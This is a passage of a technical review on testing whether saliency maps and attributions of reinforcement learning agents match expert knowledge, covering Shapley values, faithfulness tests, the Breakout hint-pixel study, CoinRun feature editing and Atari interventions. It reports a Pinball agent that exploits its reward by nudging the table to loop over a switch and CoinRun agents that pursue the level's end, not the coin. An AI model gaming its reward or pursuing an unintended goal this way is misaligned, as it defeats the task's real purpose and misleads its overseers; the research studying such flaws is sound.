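# Evaluating explanations of reinforcement learning policies against expert domain knowledge

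## Policies, explanations and what an expert can check

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and collecting rewards, without being told the right action at each step. It uses the rewards to adjust its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network with a very large set of numerical weights, and people can't work out its strategy by reading them. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining what an agent does, many of which score how much each part of the input contributed to a decision. One common way to judge such an explanation is to ask experts in the domain, such as chess masters or intensive care physicians, whether the inputs with high scores are the ones that should matter. A good match tends to raise confidence in both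 the explanation and the policy. How much it should raise confidence depends on what the explanation measures and what the experts know.

### States, actions and return

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning problem by its states, its actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. In an invented example, a battery-powered cart carries parcels down a corridor. Its state is the battery level, full or low, and its actions are "deliver" and "charge". A delivery on a full battery earns a reward of 10 and leaves the battery low. A delivery on a low battery arrives late, earns 4, and permanently strands the cart. Charging earns nothing and fills the battery.

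The agent's aim is a high return, the total reward from a given moment on. Usually later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. In *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, Bekkemoen (2023) gives several reasons for discounting, including that rewards grow more uncertain with time and that discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 10, the return cannot exceed 100.

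Suppose the cart's policy is to deliver when full and charge when low. On a low battery, charging brings 0 now, then 9 (a reward of 10, discounted once), then 0, then 7.29, and so on, for a total of about 47.4. Delivering brings 4 and then nothing. These totals are the action values, or Q-values, of the low-battery state. A Q-value is the return expected from taking a given action and then following the policy. Charging is the better action here, even though it brings no immediate reward. A deep Q-network, the kind of agent that learned many of the Atari games in the research literature, is a neural network that estimates Q-values from the screen and picks the action with the highest one.

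A policy can earn a high return and still be unfit for its job. Bekkemoen points out that the return may leave out drawbacks of real use because they are difficult or impossible to write down mathematically. The cart's reward, for instance, does not account for people in the corridor. A policy can also rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in training but fail when conditions change. If a lamp on the wall happened to light up whenever the battery was low, a policy that responded to the lamp and ignored the battery gauge would earn the same return as a sound one until the lamp stopped lighting up at the right times. Bekkemoen describes a real case in which an image classifier could use a watermark to decide what a photograph showed. Both kinds of failure are policy errors here, meaning behaviour, or a reason for behaviour, that fails the task's real purpose in conditions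 that matter.

People who run machines have practical reasons to look for such errors. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists explainability among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. Operators want reassurance about a controller's goal, especially when it reaches that goal in an unexpected way, and after a failure they need to trace the error's source.

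### How attributions work

Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they explain one of an agent's actions, a sequence of interactions with the environment, or the whole policy. A single-step explanation covers one action or one value estimate in one state, while a long-horizon explanation covers behaviour or its consequences over many steps. An attribution, which scores each input feature for its contribution to some output of the agent, is usually a single-step explanation. When the input is an image or a game board, the scores drawn over it make a saliency map.

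Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, distinguish three ways of computing saliency maps. Gradient methods compute the slope of the output with respect to each input, which measures how much the output would change if that input changed very slightly. The slope describes the network's behaviour only near the present input. If the cart's network treats every battery reading above a half as "full", the slope at a reading of 0.9 is zero, even though the output depends entirely on the battery reading. Propagation methods work backwards from the output through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed it. Perturbation methods change part of the input, for example by covering or blurring a patch of the screen, then run the network again and use the change in output as the score. They need no access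 to the inside of the network, so they work on any agent.

Changing one feature at a time can be hard to interpret because a feature's effect often depends on the others. Suppose the cart's state also records whether a parcel is waiting now, and that one will be there by the next step in any case. With a full battery, the action value of "deliver" is 52.6 if a parcel is waiting and 42.6 if none is, because the trip then earns no reward. With a low battery, the values are 4 and 0. Swapping the full battery for a low one therefore lowers the value by 48.6 when a parcel is waiting and by 42.6 when none is, so this method doesn't give a single number for the battery's contribution.

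Shapley values settle this by averaging. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a team. For n features, with v(S) the output when only the features in the set S are present, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the features of S come before i. The cart has two features and so two orders, each with weight ½. Taking "low battery, no parcel" as the starting point:

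- battery: ½ × (42.6 − 0) + ½ × (52.6 − 4) = 45.6
- parcel: ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (52.6 − 42.6) = 7

The shares add up to exactly 52.6, the whole difference between the state being explained and the starting point, which is much of the method's appeal. However, the number of sets doubles with every added feature, so programs such as SHAP estimate the shares when there are many features. Saulières names SHAP among the tools that researchers have carried over from classifiers to agents. Whoever runs the method must also choose what v stands for, which may be an action value, the probability of an action or even the return, and how to represent an absent feature. Here, "low battery" stood in for a missing battery reading, and an average battery level would have produced different shares from the same policy.

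### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Researchers often confuse the two. The distinction was drawn for language processing but applies unchanged to agents. For the lamp-following cart, an explanation that scored the lamp high would be faithful but implausible, while one that scored the battery gauge high would be plausible to dispatchers but unfaithful.

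Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the program's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and that human judgement therefore measures only plausibility.

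Even when explanations improve people's decisions in a study, they may not reflect how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a made-up system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. Yet the highlights have no connection with how the system reached any answer.

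In practice, plausibility has been easier to measure. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look reasonable. Of the 181 papers with some quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common criterion, according to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023). Nauta and colleagues also repeat a warning that when an explanation looks unreasonable, the fault may lie in the model's reasoning or in the explanation method, and an expert cannot tell which by inspection. Explanations that look reasonable can also mislead. Some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines, and a viewer who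 sees the outline of the right object may mistake it for evidence about the model.

### Testing faithfulness

Nobody can observe a network's "reasons" directly, so researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input or the network and measuring what happens. If the high-scoring features drive the output, deleting them should change it a lot, and deleting the low-scoring ones should change it little. An insertion test starts from a blank or scrambled input and restores features, highest score first. If the attribution is faithful, the output should return quickly. A third test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

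In 2022, Huber and colleagues applied the last two tests to deep Q-networks, already an old design, trained on the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They described their benchmark as the first of its kind for deep reinforcement learning. They produced the maps with five perturbation methods and ran the tests on 1,000 states from each game. Occlusion Sensitivity covers patches of the screen with a single colour. Noise Sensitivity blurs small circles. RISE applies many random masks and averages the results. LIME blanks out groups of similar neighbouring pixels and fits a simple model to the agent's responses. SARFA is meant to separate effects on the chosen action from effects on the other actions.

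Most of the methods passed the randomisation test. The main exception was Noise Sensitivity, whose maps depended little on the weights of the output layer, which most directly influences the agent's decision. Huber and colleagues traced this to the method's formula, which adds up changes over all actions. When they scored only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on those weights.

For the insertion test, they hid the screen with either black or random noise, uncovered 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the screen), and recorded the area under the curve of the agent's output. They measured two outputs, because a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. Subtracting the average Q-value of all actions leaves an estimate of how good the action is, called the advantage. For the cart on a low battery, the Q-values are 47.4 and 4 and their average is 25.7,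 so charging has an advantage of 21.7.

No method did well on all four versions of the test. On Pac-Man, Occlusion Sensitivity with black patches scored 3.08 for Q-values when the test also used black to hide the screen, while maps of random numbers scored 0.53. When the test used random noise instead, Occlusion Sensitivity scored 0.54 and the random maps 0.85. Changing the patches from black to grey reversed the pattern, with Occlusion Sensitivity scoring 0.32 when black hid the screen and 2.98 when noise did. In the main comparison, random maps scored highest on Frostbite and Space Invaders when the test combined random noise with the advantage. Their lead was tiny compared with the variation between states, so the real methods probably did no better than chance there.

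Huber and colleagues conclude that each method measures something narrower than what mattered to the agent. For example, every method except SARFA frequently highlighted the Pac-Man score display. The score indicates fairly well how the game is going, but a player does not need it to choose a move. An expert who read the map as an explanation of the move might report an error when the map had only picked up the agent's estimate of its prospects. Huber and colleagues also tried 4,918 combinations of settings, using the insertion test to choose among them, and warned against the usual practice of adjusting settings by hand until the maps look reasonable. That practice favors plausible-looking maps before any expert has seen them.

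Later work has not produced an agreed test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

### From explanation to verdict

An expert check relies on two assumptions and two inferences, any of which can be wrong. The assumptions are that the explanation shows what the policy uses and that the expert knows what a sound policy should use. The expert then infers an error from a mismatch and takes a match as a sign that there is none.

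The first fails when the explanation is unfaithful, or when it is faithful but people misread it. Huber and colleagues point out that when a hypothesis drawn from a saliency map turns out to be false, the map may have been faulty or the viewer may have misinterpreted it.

The second link concerns what the expert knows, and this varies a good deal in kind:

- Marked features: experts point out the inputs that matter, as a dispatcher might circle the battery gauge. A program can then compare the marks with the attribution, for instance by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover.
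- Gaze: an eye tracker records where skilled people look while doing the task. This asks nobody for an opinion, though people also look at things that play no part in their decision.
- Physical laws: a longer trip drains more charge, and an explanation in which distance saves the battery conflicts with physics.
- Clinical judgement: physicians weigh signs, history and likely effects of treatment, and may reasonably disagree.
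- Formal rules: "never leave the dock below a fifth of full charge" is a rule that a program can check by itself.

A formal rule has a lower error rate, but it does not necessarily describe how the policy works. In its catalogue of evaluation methods, DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, distinguishes tests of fidelity, or faithfulness, from tests of plausibility by the source of the reference answer. Comparing an explanation with the reference can test fidelity if the way the data was produced uniquely determines the correct rationale. If the reference comes from human judgement, the comparison tests plausibility. Even the first kind of test needs care with a learned policy, because a task may have one correct rationale and the policy may have learned another.

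Experts can also be wrong about what a good policy must use. Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that rewards define an agent's goal only indirectly, so its strategy may differ from what people expect even when it is optimal for the reward. An unexpected strategy may be a discovery or a sign that the reward was badly chosen, and an expert cannot tell which from the surprise alone. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which concerns language models, adds that how well a person can judge an explanation depends on their expertise, and that evaluation should allow for several valid explanations of the same output. Scoring against a single expert's annotations would count all but one of those explanations as mistakes.

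The third link, from match or mismatch to a verdict on the policy, can fail even when the explanation is faithful and the expert is knowledgeable. An importance score does not show how the policy uses a feature. A cart that charged when its battery was full and made deliveries when it was low would depend on its battery gauge as heavily as a sensible cart would. The choice of states can also mislead the expert. If the lamp is off in every example the dispatcher sees, the maps may look normal.

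Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined this last problem in image classifiers. They planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images so that it was associated with one label. They counted a model as flawed if adding the shortcut to other images changed its prediction to that label more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut. On images without the shortcut, the explanations could not conclusively separate flawed models from normal ones. On images with it, attributions tended to highlight the shortcut even when the model did not rely on it.

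Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the three kinds of explanation tested was effective for spotting shortcuts when participants had not been warned about them. With a warning, only one was effective, a method that scores concepts the user has named in advance, and only for shortcuts visible in the image. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way of comparing explanation methods and argues that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts. The study also tested classifiers rather than reinforcement learning policies. An agent's choices also depend on delayed rewards that may not be visible in the current state, so a viewer has less information for judging them.

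### Four outcomes

If each step from the policy to the expert's judgment can fail, an expert check is best treated like a medical test, which is useful to the extent that its results correlate with the condition. Here the condition is whether the policy is flawed, and the test result is whether the explanation looks wrong to the expert.

| | Explanation looks right | Explanation looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
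| **Policy is sound** | Correct pass | False alarm |
| **Policy is flawed** | False reassurance | Flaw caught |

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* describes a problem similar to false reassurance: "misleading explanations", which are plausible explanations of wrong decisions. That term applies to individual decisions, while false reassurance concerns the whole policy. A flawed policy can make correct decisions for a long time, as the cart does while the lamp works, and all its explanations in that period may look plausible.

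To illustrate what the table implies with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of the policies that reach an expert are flawed, and that the check catches 60% of the flawed policies and passes 80% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 policies, 200 are flawed, and the check catches 120 of these and misses 80. Of the 800 sound policies, it passes 640 and wrongly fails 160. In total, 720 policies pass and 280 fail. A policy that passes has an 11% chance of being flawed (80/720), and one that fails has a 43% chance (120/280).

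A pass nearly halves the initial 20% probability that a policy is flawed, and a failure more than doubles it. But more than half of the policies that fail are sound, so a failure justifies investigating a policy more than discarding it. The expert is right in 760 cases out of 1,000, whereas someone who approved every policy without checking would be right in 800. Whether the check is worth having therefore depends on how much worse it is to release a flawed policy than to hold back a sound one. In intensive care, the difference could be very large.

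The results also depend on how common flaws are. If half of all policies were flawed and the expert did as well as before, a third of those that passed would be flawed. The results depend too on how developers choose the explanations. If they tuned their maps to please experts, the check might pass 95% of sound policies and catch only 30% of flawed ones. Experts would then approve 900 of the original 1,000 policies, and 140 of those, or 16%, would be flawed. Experts would like the explanations more, but their approval would be weaker evidence that a policy is sound.

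This arithmetic requires two rates, the share of flawed policies that the check catches and the share of sound ones that it passes. To estimate them, researchers need policies that they know to be flawed or sound from evidence other than the explanation. They can train a flaw into an agent on purpose, or make an intervention, a deliberate change to the environment or input, and observe how the policy responds. In the cart example, unscrewing the bulb would be enough of an intervention.

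## Saliency maps for agents with a known flaw

The surest way to get a flawed policy for such a test is to build one deliberately. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) built a flawed Atari agent and asked students whether saliency maps helped them tell it from a sound one. This was the first well-known test of whether saliency maps reveal when a policy succeeds for the wrong reasons.

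### Blurring the screen

The agents in this study are actor-critics. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates the return from the current state. One neural network computes both from the current frame and a memory of earlier ones.

To measure how much a spot on the screen matters, Greydanus and colleagues blur it and run the network again. If I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen spot and fades to 0 away from it, the altered frame is, pixel by pixel,

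I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

A grey square over the same spot would remove information too, but it would add a colour and edges that the network might react to. Blurring the ball in Pong mainly makes its position less certain. The saliency of the spot is half the squared change in the policy's logits, the raw scores that the network gives the actions before converting them to probabilities:

S = ½ Σₐ (ℓₐ − ℓ′ₐ)²

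Here ℓₐ is the logit of action a for the original frame and ℓ′ₐ is the logit of the same action for the blurred frame. Repeating this at every fifth pixel across and down gives a map of the whole screen. If blurring the ball changes the logits of "left", "stay" and "right" from 2, 1 and 0 to 0, 1 and 2, the saliency is ½ × (4 + 0 + 4) = 4, and the agent now prefers "right" to "left".

The formula can also give a high score to a spot that has no effect on the choice. Suppose the blur raises all three logits by 1. The saliency is 1.5, but the probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Squaring also hides whether an object made an action more or less attractive. Huber and colleagues later benchmarked this method under the name Noise Sensitivity and also found that summing over all actions was a weakness. The blur changes only the current frame, so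 an object that the agent tracks through its memory may barely show up on the map.

The critic gets its own map, computed as half the squared change in its value estimate. The actor chooses what to do next while the critic estimates how well the game is going, and the regions that matter to them usually differ. In Space Invaders, the critic's map could highlight an alien that the agent had just shot while the actor's map highlighted the next target. A combined map would not show which of the two aliens affected the agent's aim.

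### The hint pixels

To plant a flaw, Greydanus and colleagues added a hint to each frame: a few pixels at the top that encoded the most probable next move of a strong "expert" agent. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's moves. The "overfit" agents received correct hints and could rely on those pixels alone. The control agents received random hints, so they had to use the ball, the paddle and the other objects in the game. Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested.

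They then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. Greydanus (2017), in a blog post about the project, describes them as engineering students with little or no experience of deep reinforcement learning or Atari. The students watched videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They answered multiple-choice questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps added and answered again.

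Without the maps, 11 people (35.5%) correctly named the control agent as having the more robust strategy, and 15 (48.4%) named the overfit agent. With the maps, 18 (58.1%) named the control agent and 8 (25.8%) named the overfit agent. The share who couldn't tell was 16.1% both times.

The survey also asked which piece of visual information each agent mainly used. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% of respondents named the ball for the overfit agent and 41.9% named it for the control agent. With the maps, 67.7% said the overfit agent used the hint pixels. Some still chose the ball, probably because the overfit agent's maps highlighted both the ball and the hints in some frames. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell to 32.3%. Greydanus and colleagues attributed this drop to maps that showed the agent tracking the paddle, ball and bricks together.

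With the maps, 21 students identified the hint pixels as the overfit agent's main cue, but only 18 picked the control agent as more robust. At least three students therefore read the map correctly but still did not pick the more robust agent. In their written answers, participants who changed their minds generally said they did so after seeing the first agent focus on "the green dots".

The improvement is encouraging, but it is a net gain of only seven students. The published totals do not show how many students changed their answers in each direction. If seven moved to the correct answer and none moved away from it, a split at least that lopsided would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time. If nine moved to it and two moved away, the figure is 6.5%. Everyone also saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice, so a second viewing may account for part of the gain. Students who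 see a row of dots light up can also guess what the researchers want them to notice.

The flaw was also easy to spot because the dots sat apart from everything else on the screen and had no role in Breakout. Even a poor player could tell that they should not matter. A policy that misuses the ball or the bricks would be much harder to catch. The agents had also learned by imitation, one frame at a time, rather than from reward. Copying the hint was correct at every step, so a single-step explanation could show the whole flaw. That may not be true for an agent that learns from delayed rewards. Even under these conditions, 13 of the 31 students did not choose correctly when they had the maps.

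The control agents are the best part of the design, because they also had dots on the screen and their maps still looked different from those of the flawed agents. The attributions that Adebayo and colleagues tested on image classifiers were worse at making this distinction. When the image contained a hospital tag, maps from classifiers that ignored the tag scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to the map expected of a classifier that relied on it. Unrelated images score close to 0 on this scale. Greydanus and colleagues give no comparable number, and their survey doesn't measure how often people would wrongly reject a sound agent seen on its own, because the students always compared two agents.

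### Diagnoses of unplanted flaws

Greydanus and colleagues also used their maps to look for flaws they had not planted, in three games where their agents never reached human level. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Several partly trained agents seemed to track the emptied corridors as a stand-in for their own position, and the maps highlighted neither the ghosts nor Pac-Man. In Frostbite, where the player leaps between floating platforms, the map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen when it should have highlighted the next platform. In the racing game Enduro, the map highlighted distant mountains but not a car the agent needed to avoid.

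These readings are plausible, but the researchers already knew that the agents played badly. Someone looking for the cause of a known failure will probably find something odd on the map, and there were no maps from good players of the same games for comparison. The Ms. Pac-Man map did prompt a useful check of the reward, which turned out to be zero when a ghost caught the agent. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the agent could not learn from such a sparse signal that being caught is bad. They left it to future work to use such findings to guide agents, so it remains unknown whether a penalty for being caught would have fixed the problem. They also relied on maps to explain how the Breakout agent tunnels through the bricks, and other researchers later tested that explanation by changing the game. Later work also looked more closely at Pong agents, whose maps they had read in the same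 way.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found a flaw in an agent that played Atari Pinball better than people do. After long training, the agent's saliency maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. When the researchers looked at the games behind those maps, they saw the agent nudge the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely. On a real machine, a few strong shoves would trigger the tilt mechanism. Anyone who has played pinball expects the flippers to matter, so ordinary domain knowledge was enough to make the maps look wrong. However, the trick was visible in the play itself, and the maps were mainly useful for showing the researchers where to look.

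*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness that nobody planted and that an expert could have missed. The researchers added up saliency over each object in Breakout and averaged it over a fixed set of frames, which gives a number for each object instead of a picture to interpret. The bricks received about 60% of the total in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. QR-DQN agents scored about as well as A2C and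 PPO agents in the normal game, so the score alone did not reveal the weakness. A Breakout player would probably not have objected to the saliency maps either, since bricks are a sensible thing to look at. The researchers found the weakness by comparing algorithms and changing the game.

### Testing a diagnosis by editing the agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) provide stronger evidence for attribution, because they used it to predict what an agent would get wrong if they removed part of its network. Their agent plays CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates a new level each time, so the agent cannot memorise the levels. Only the coin earns a reward, so the critic's estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

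They attribute this estimate to the activity of a hidden layer in the middle of the network, where they found units that respond to objects in the game. The method, integrated gradients, starts with the whole layer at zero, scales it up to its actual activity, and adds up each unit's contribution along the way:

attribution = a × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

Here a is the layer's activity for the current image, F is the rest of the network, α runs from 0 to 1, and the multiplication is unit by unit. The attributions add up to the critic's estimate minus what the estimate would be if the layer's activity were zero. Unlike the squared scores of Greydanus and colleagues, they keep their sign, so a coin can get a positive attribution and an enemy a negative one. Hilton and colleagues then group the units into a few features and label each one by looking at the images that activate it most, for example "buzzsaw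 obstacle" or "enemy moving left".

The agent failed about one level in 200, and some of these failures were examined frame by frame. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent drifted too far to the right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. In a third, the platform it was going to land on dropped out of view, and the agent fell short. The agent has no memory, so a hazard or platform that goes out of view has no effect on its next move.

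They also searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. At one such moment, the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching character as a buzzsaw. Both errors lasted a single step and did not affect the play.

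These are careful readings of hand-picked examples, and on their own they would be little better than the Ms. Pac-Man diagnosis. The test came when Hilton and colleagues altered the network's weights so that later layers could no longer use a given feature. If the label "buzzsaw obstacle" was right, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play normally. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

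| Share of levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had the effects expected from the labels. Failures due to buzzsaws rose more than thirtyfold in one case and did not rise in the other. The increase in failures due to right-moving enemies in the third row is not surprising, since enemies can turn round. The result also shows that a feature found through the critic's estimate affected the agent's actions, which the attributions alone could not establish.

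Removing the buzzsaw feature increased failures only about two fifths as much as making the buzzsaws invisible (last row), so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis did not find. An explanation can therefore be right about a feature and still miss much of what the policy uses. The edits also tested only the labels, not the explanations of individual failures. Testing whether the agent failed because an enemy hid the buzzsaw would require replaying that level without the enemy in the way.

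### When plausible maps go with good policies

Hilton and colleagues also offer rare evidence on whether policies are better when their explanations make sense to people. They varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and trained two agents for each number. Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features were interpretable, partly by whether the attributions made sense. For example, an attribution to a background object counted against a feature.

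Agents trained on 100 levels completed 63% of new levels on average, and the researchers judged 20% of their features interpretable. With 10,000 training levels the figures were 97% and 68%, and with 100,000 they were 99% and 84%. Overall, agents with more interpretable features completed more new levels, even though all the agents did about equally well on their training levels. But between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on new levels rose from 63% to 74% while the share of interpretable features fell slightly, from 20% to 14%. The judges also disagreed widely about one agent trained on 100 levels, with one finding 52.5% of its features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues call the results "primarily illustrative", since the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on and stopped once the trend seemed clear.

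This comparison could not reveal one flaw, because the new levels also had the coin at the far end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a slightly different version of CoinRun and then moved the coin. The agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and got the same result. The agent for which coins had positive attributions also runs past coins placed elsewhere.

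That makes the coin attributions a good example of false reassurance. Anyone who knows the game would approve of them, and they may even be faithful on ordinary levels. Hilton and colleagues had noticed the underlying difficulty. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network could raise its estimate by 1% for each, or raise it by 3% for the coin and lower it by 1% for the wall, with much the same effect. An attribution to the coin on these levels is therefore little help in predicting what the agent will do when the coin and wall are apart. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels.

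Langosco and colleagues also examined what their agents' critics had learned. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimated value, which was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The saliency maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, which could have given a suspicious viewer a clue to the flaw. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it got that far, so the wall was not the actor's goal either. Even a perfectly faithful saliency map of the critic would therefore have explained a preference that the agent's actions did not follow.

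## Testing saliency claims by changing the game: Breakout and Amidar

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun to find out what their agents pursued. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used the same approach to test claims that researchers had drawn from saliency maps. They rewrote such claims as predictions about what should happen when the game changes, then changed the game to see whether the predictions held.

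### A survey of saliency claims

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited any of four kinds of saliency map. They found 46 claims, spread across 11 of the papers, that used a map as evidence about an agent's behaviour. All 46 treated a bright region as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 (87%) were also about what the policy had learned. One of these, about the racing game Enduro, was that the agent recognises dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains and gets ready early for the next race. Only three claims (7%) came with any further experimental evidence.

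Those three tests were simple. In Ms. Pac-Man, saliency maps suggested that an agent had memorised positions, so the researchers placed an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training, and the agent did not eat it. The same researchers turned a formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, but the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface for air, another team suspected that an agent had not learned what a low oxygen meter meant. They watched it play more games and found that suffocation was its main cause of death.

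All three tests supported the claim, but people rarely publish readings they have refuted themselves, so these results are weak evidence for the other 43. The 7% also depends on what counts as a claim. The list includes eight untested readings by Greydanus and colleagues, including the one about tunnelling in Breakout, but leaves out their experiment with the hint pixels, which was a real test.

Atrey and colleagues call many of these claims subjective, because no saliency method defines "aiming" or "avoiding". The method gives a number for each pixel, and the viewer decides what behavior those numbers show. Atrey and colleagues also call some claims unfalsifiable, such as the statement that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. This seems slightly too harsh. An experimenter could swap the diver for an enemy in the same place, and the agent should act the same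 way if it confuses the two. But the original claim came with no such prediction, and neither did another that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when it has few cars left to pass.

People understand video games in terms of objects and causes, and Atrey and colleagues think this biases how people read saliency maps. Viewers expect each bright patch to match an object that the network represents, and a pattern of patches to match a strategy. A skilled player probably has more of these expectations than a novice.

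### Turning a reading into a prediction

To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

{concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

For Breakout, the claim becomes that the bricks' salience shows the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball towards it. An experimenter can test the claim in this form by varying the tunnel and measuring where the ball goes.

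They sort possible changes by whether they affect the pixels, the underlying state of the game, or the concepts in the claim:

- A distortion changes only the pixels. An example is noise that people cannot see but that alters the network's output.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the pixels and the game state but keeps the concept. Reflecting the Breakout screen moves a tunnel from left to right, and it is still a tunnel.
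- A fat-hand intervention also changes a concept that the experimenter meant to leave alone. Teleporting the player to a new part of a maze changes its location, but also its distance from every enemy.

The category depends on the claim. A reflection preserves "tunnel" but not "tunnel on the left".

Most saliency maps come from distortions such as blurring, which produce images the game could never render. Atrey and colleagues instead edited the game state and let the game render the new image. They used *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018), a set of rebuilt Atari games designed so that researchers can pause, edit and resume them. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already used a similar simulator of the maze game Amidar to find where agents fail to generalise.

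The researchers trained the agents with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, for 40 million iterations. For each altered state, they made perturbation, gradient and object maps. To make an object map, they covered a whole object with the background colour and recorded the change in output. They defined an object's saliency as the average map value in a box around it.

### The tunnel in Breakout

Good Breakout players deliberately dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks to send the ball above it, where it bounces off the ceiling and clears many bricks quickly. When a saliency map highlights the area around a nearly finished tunnel, a natural interpretation is that the agent is aiming there.

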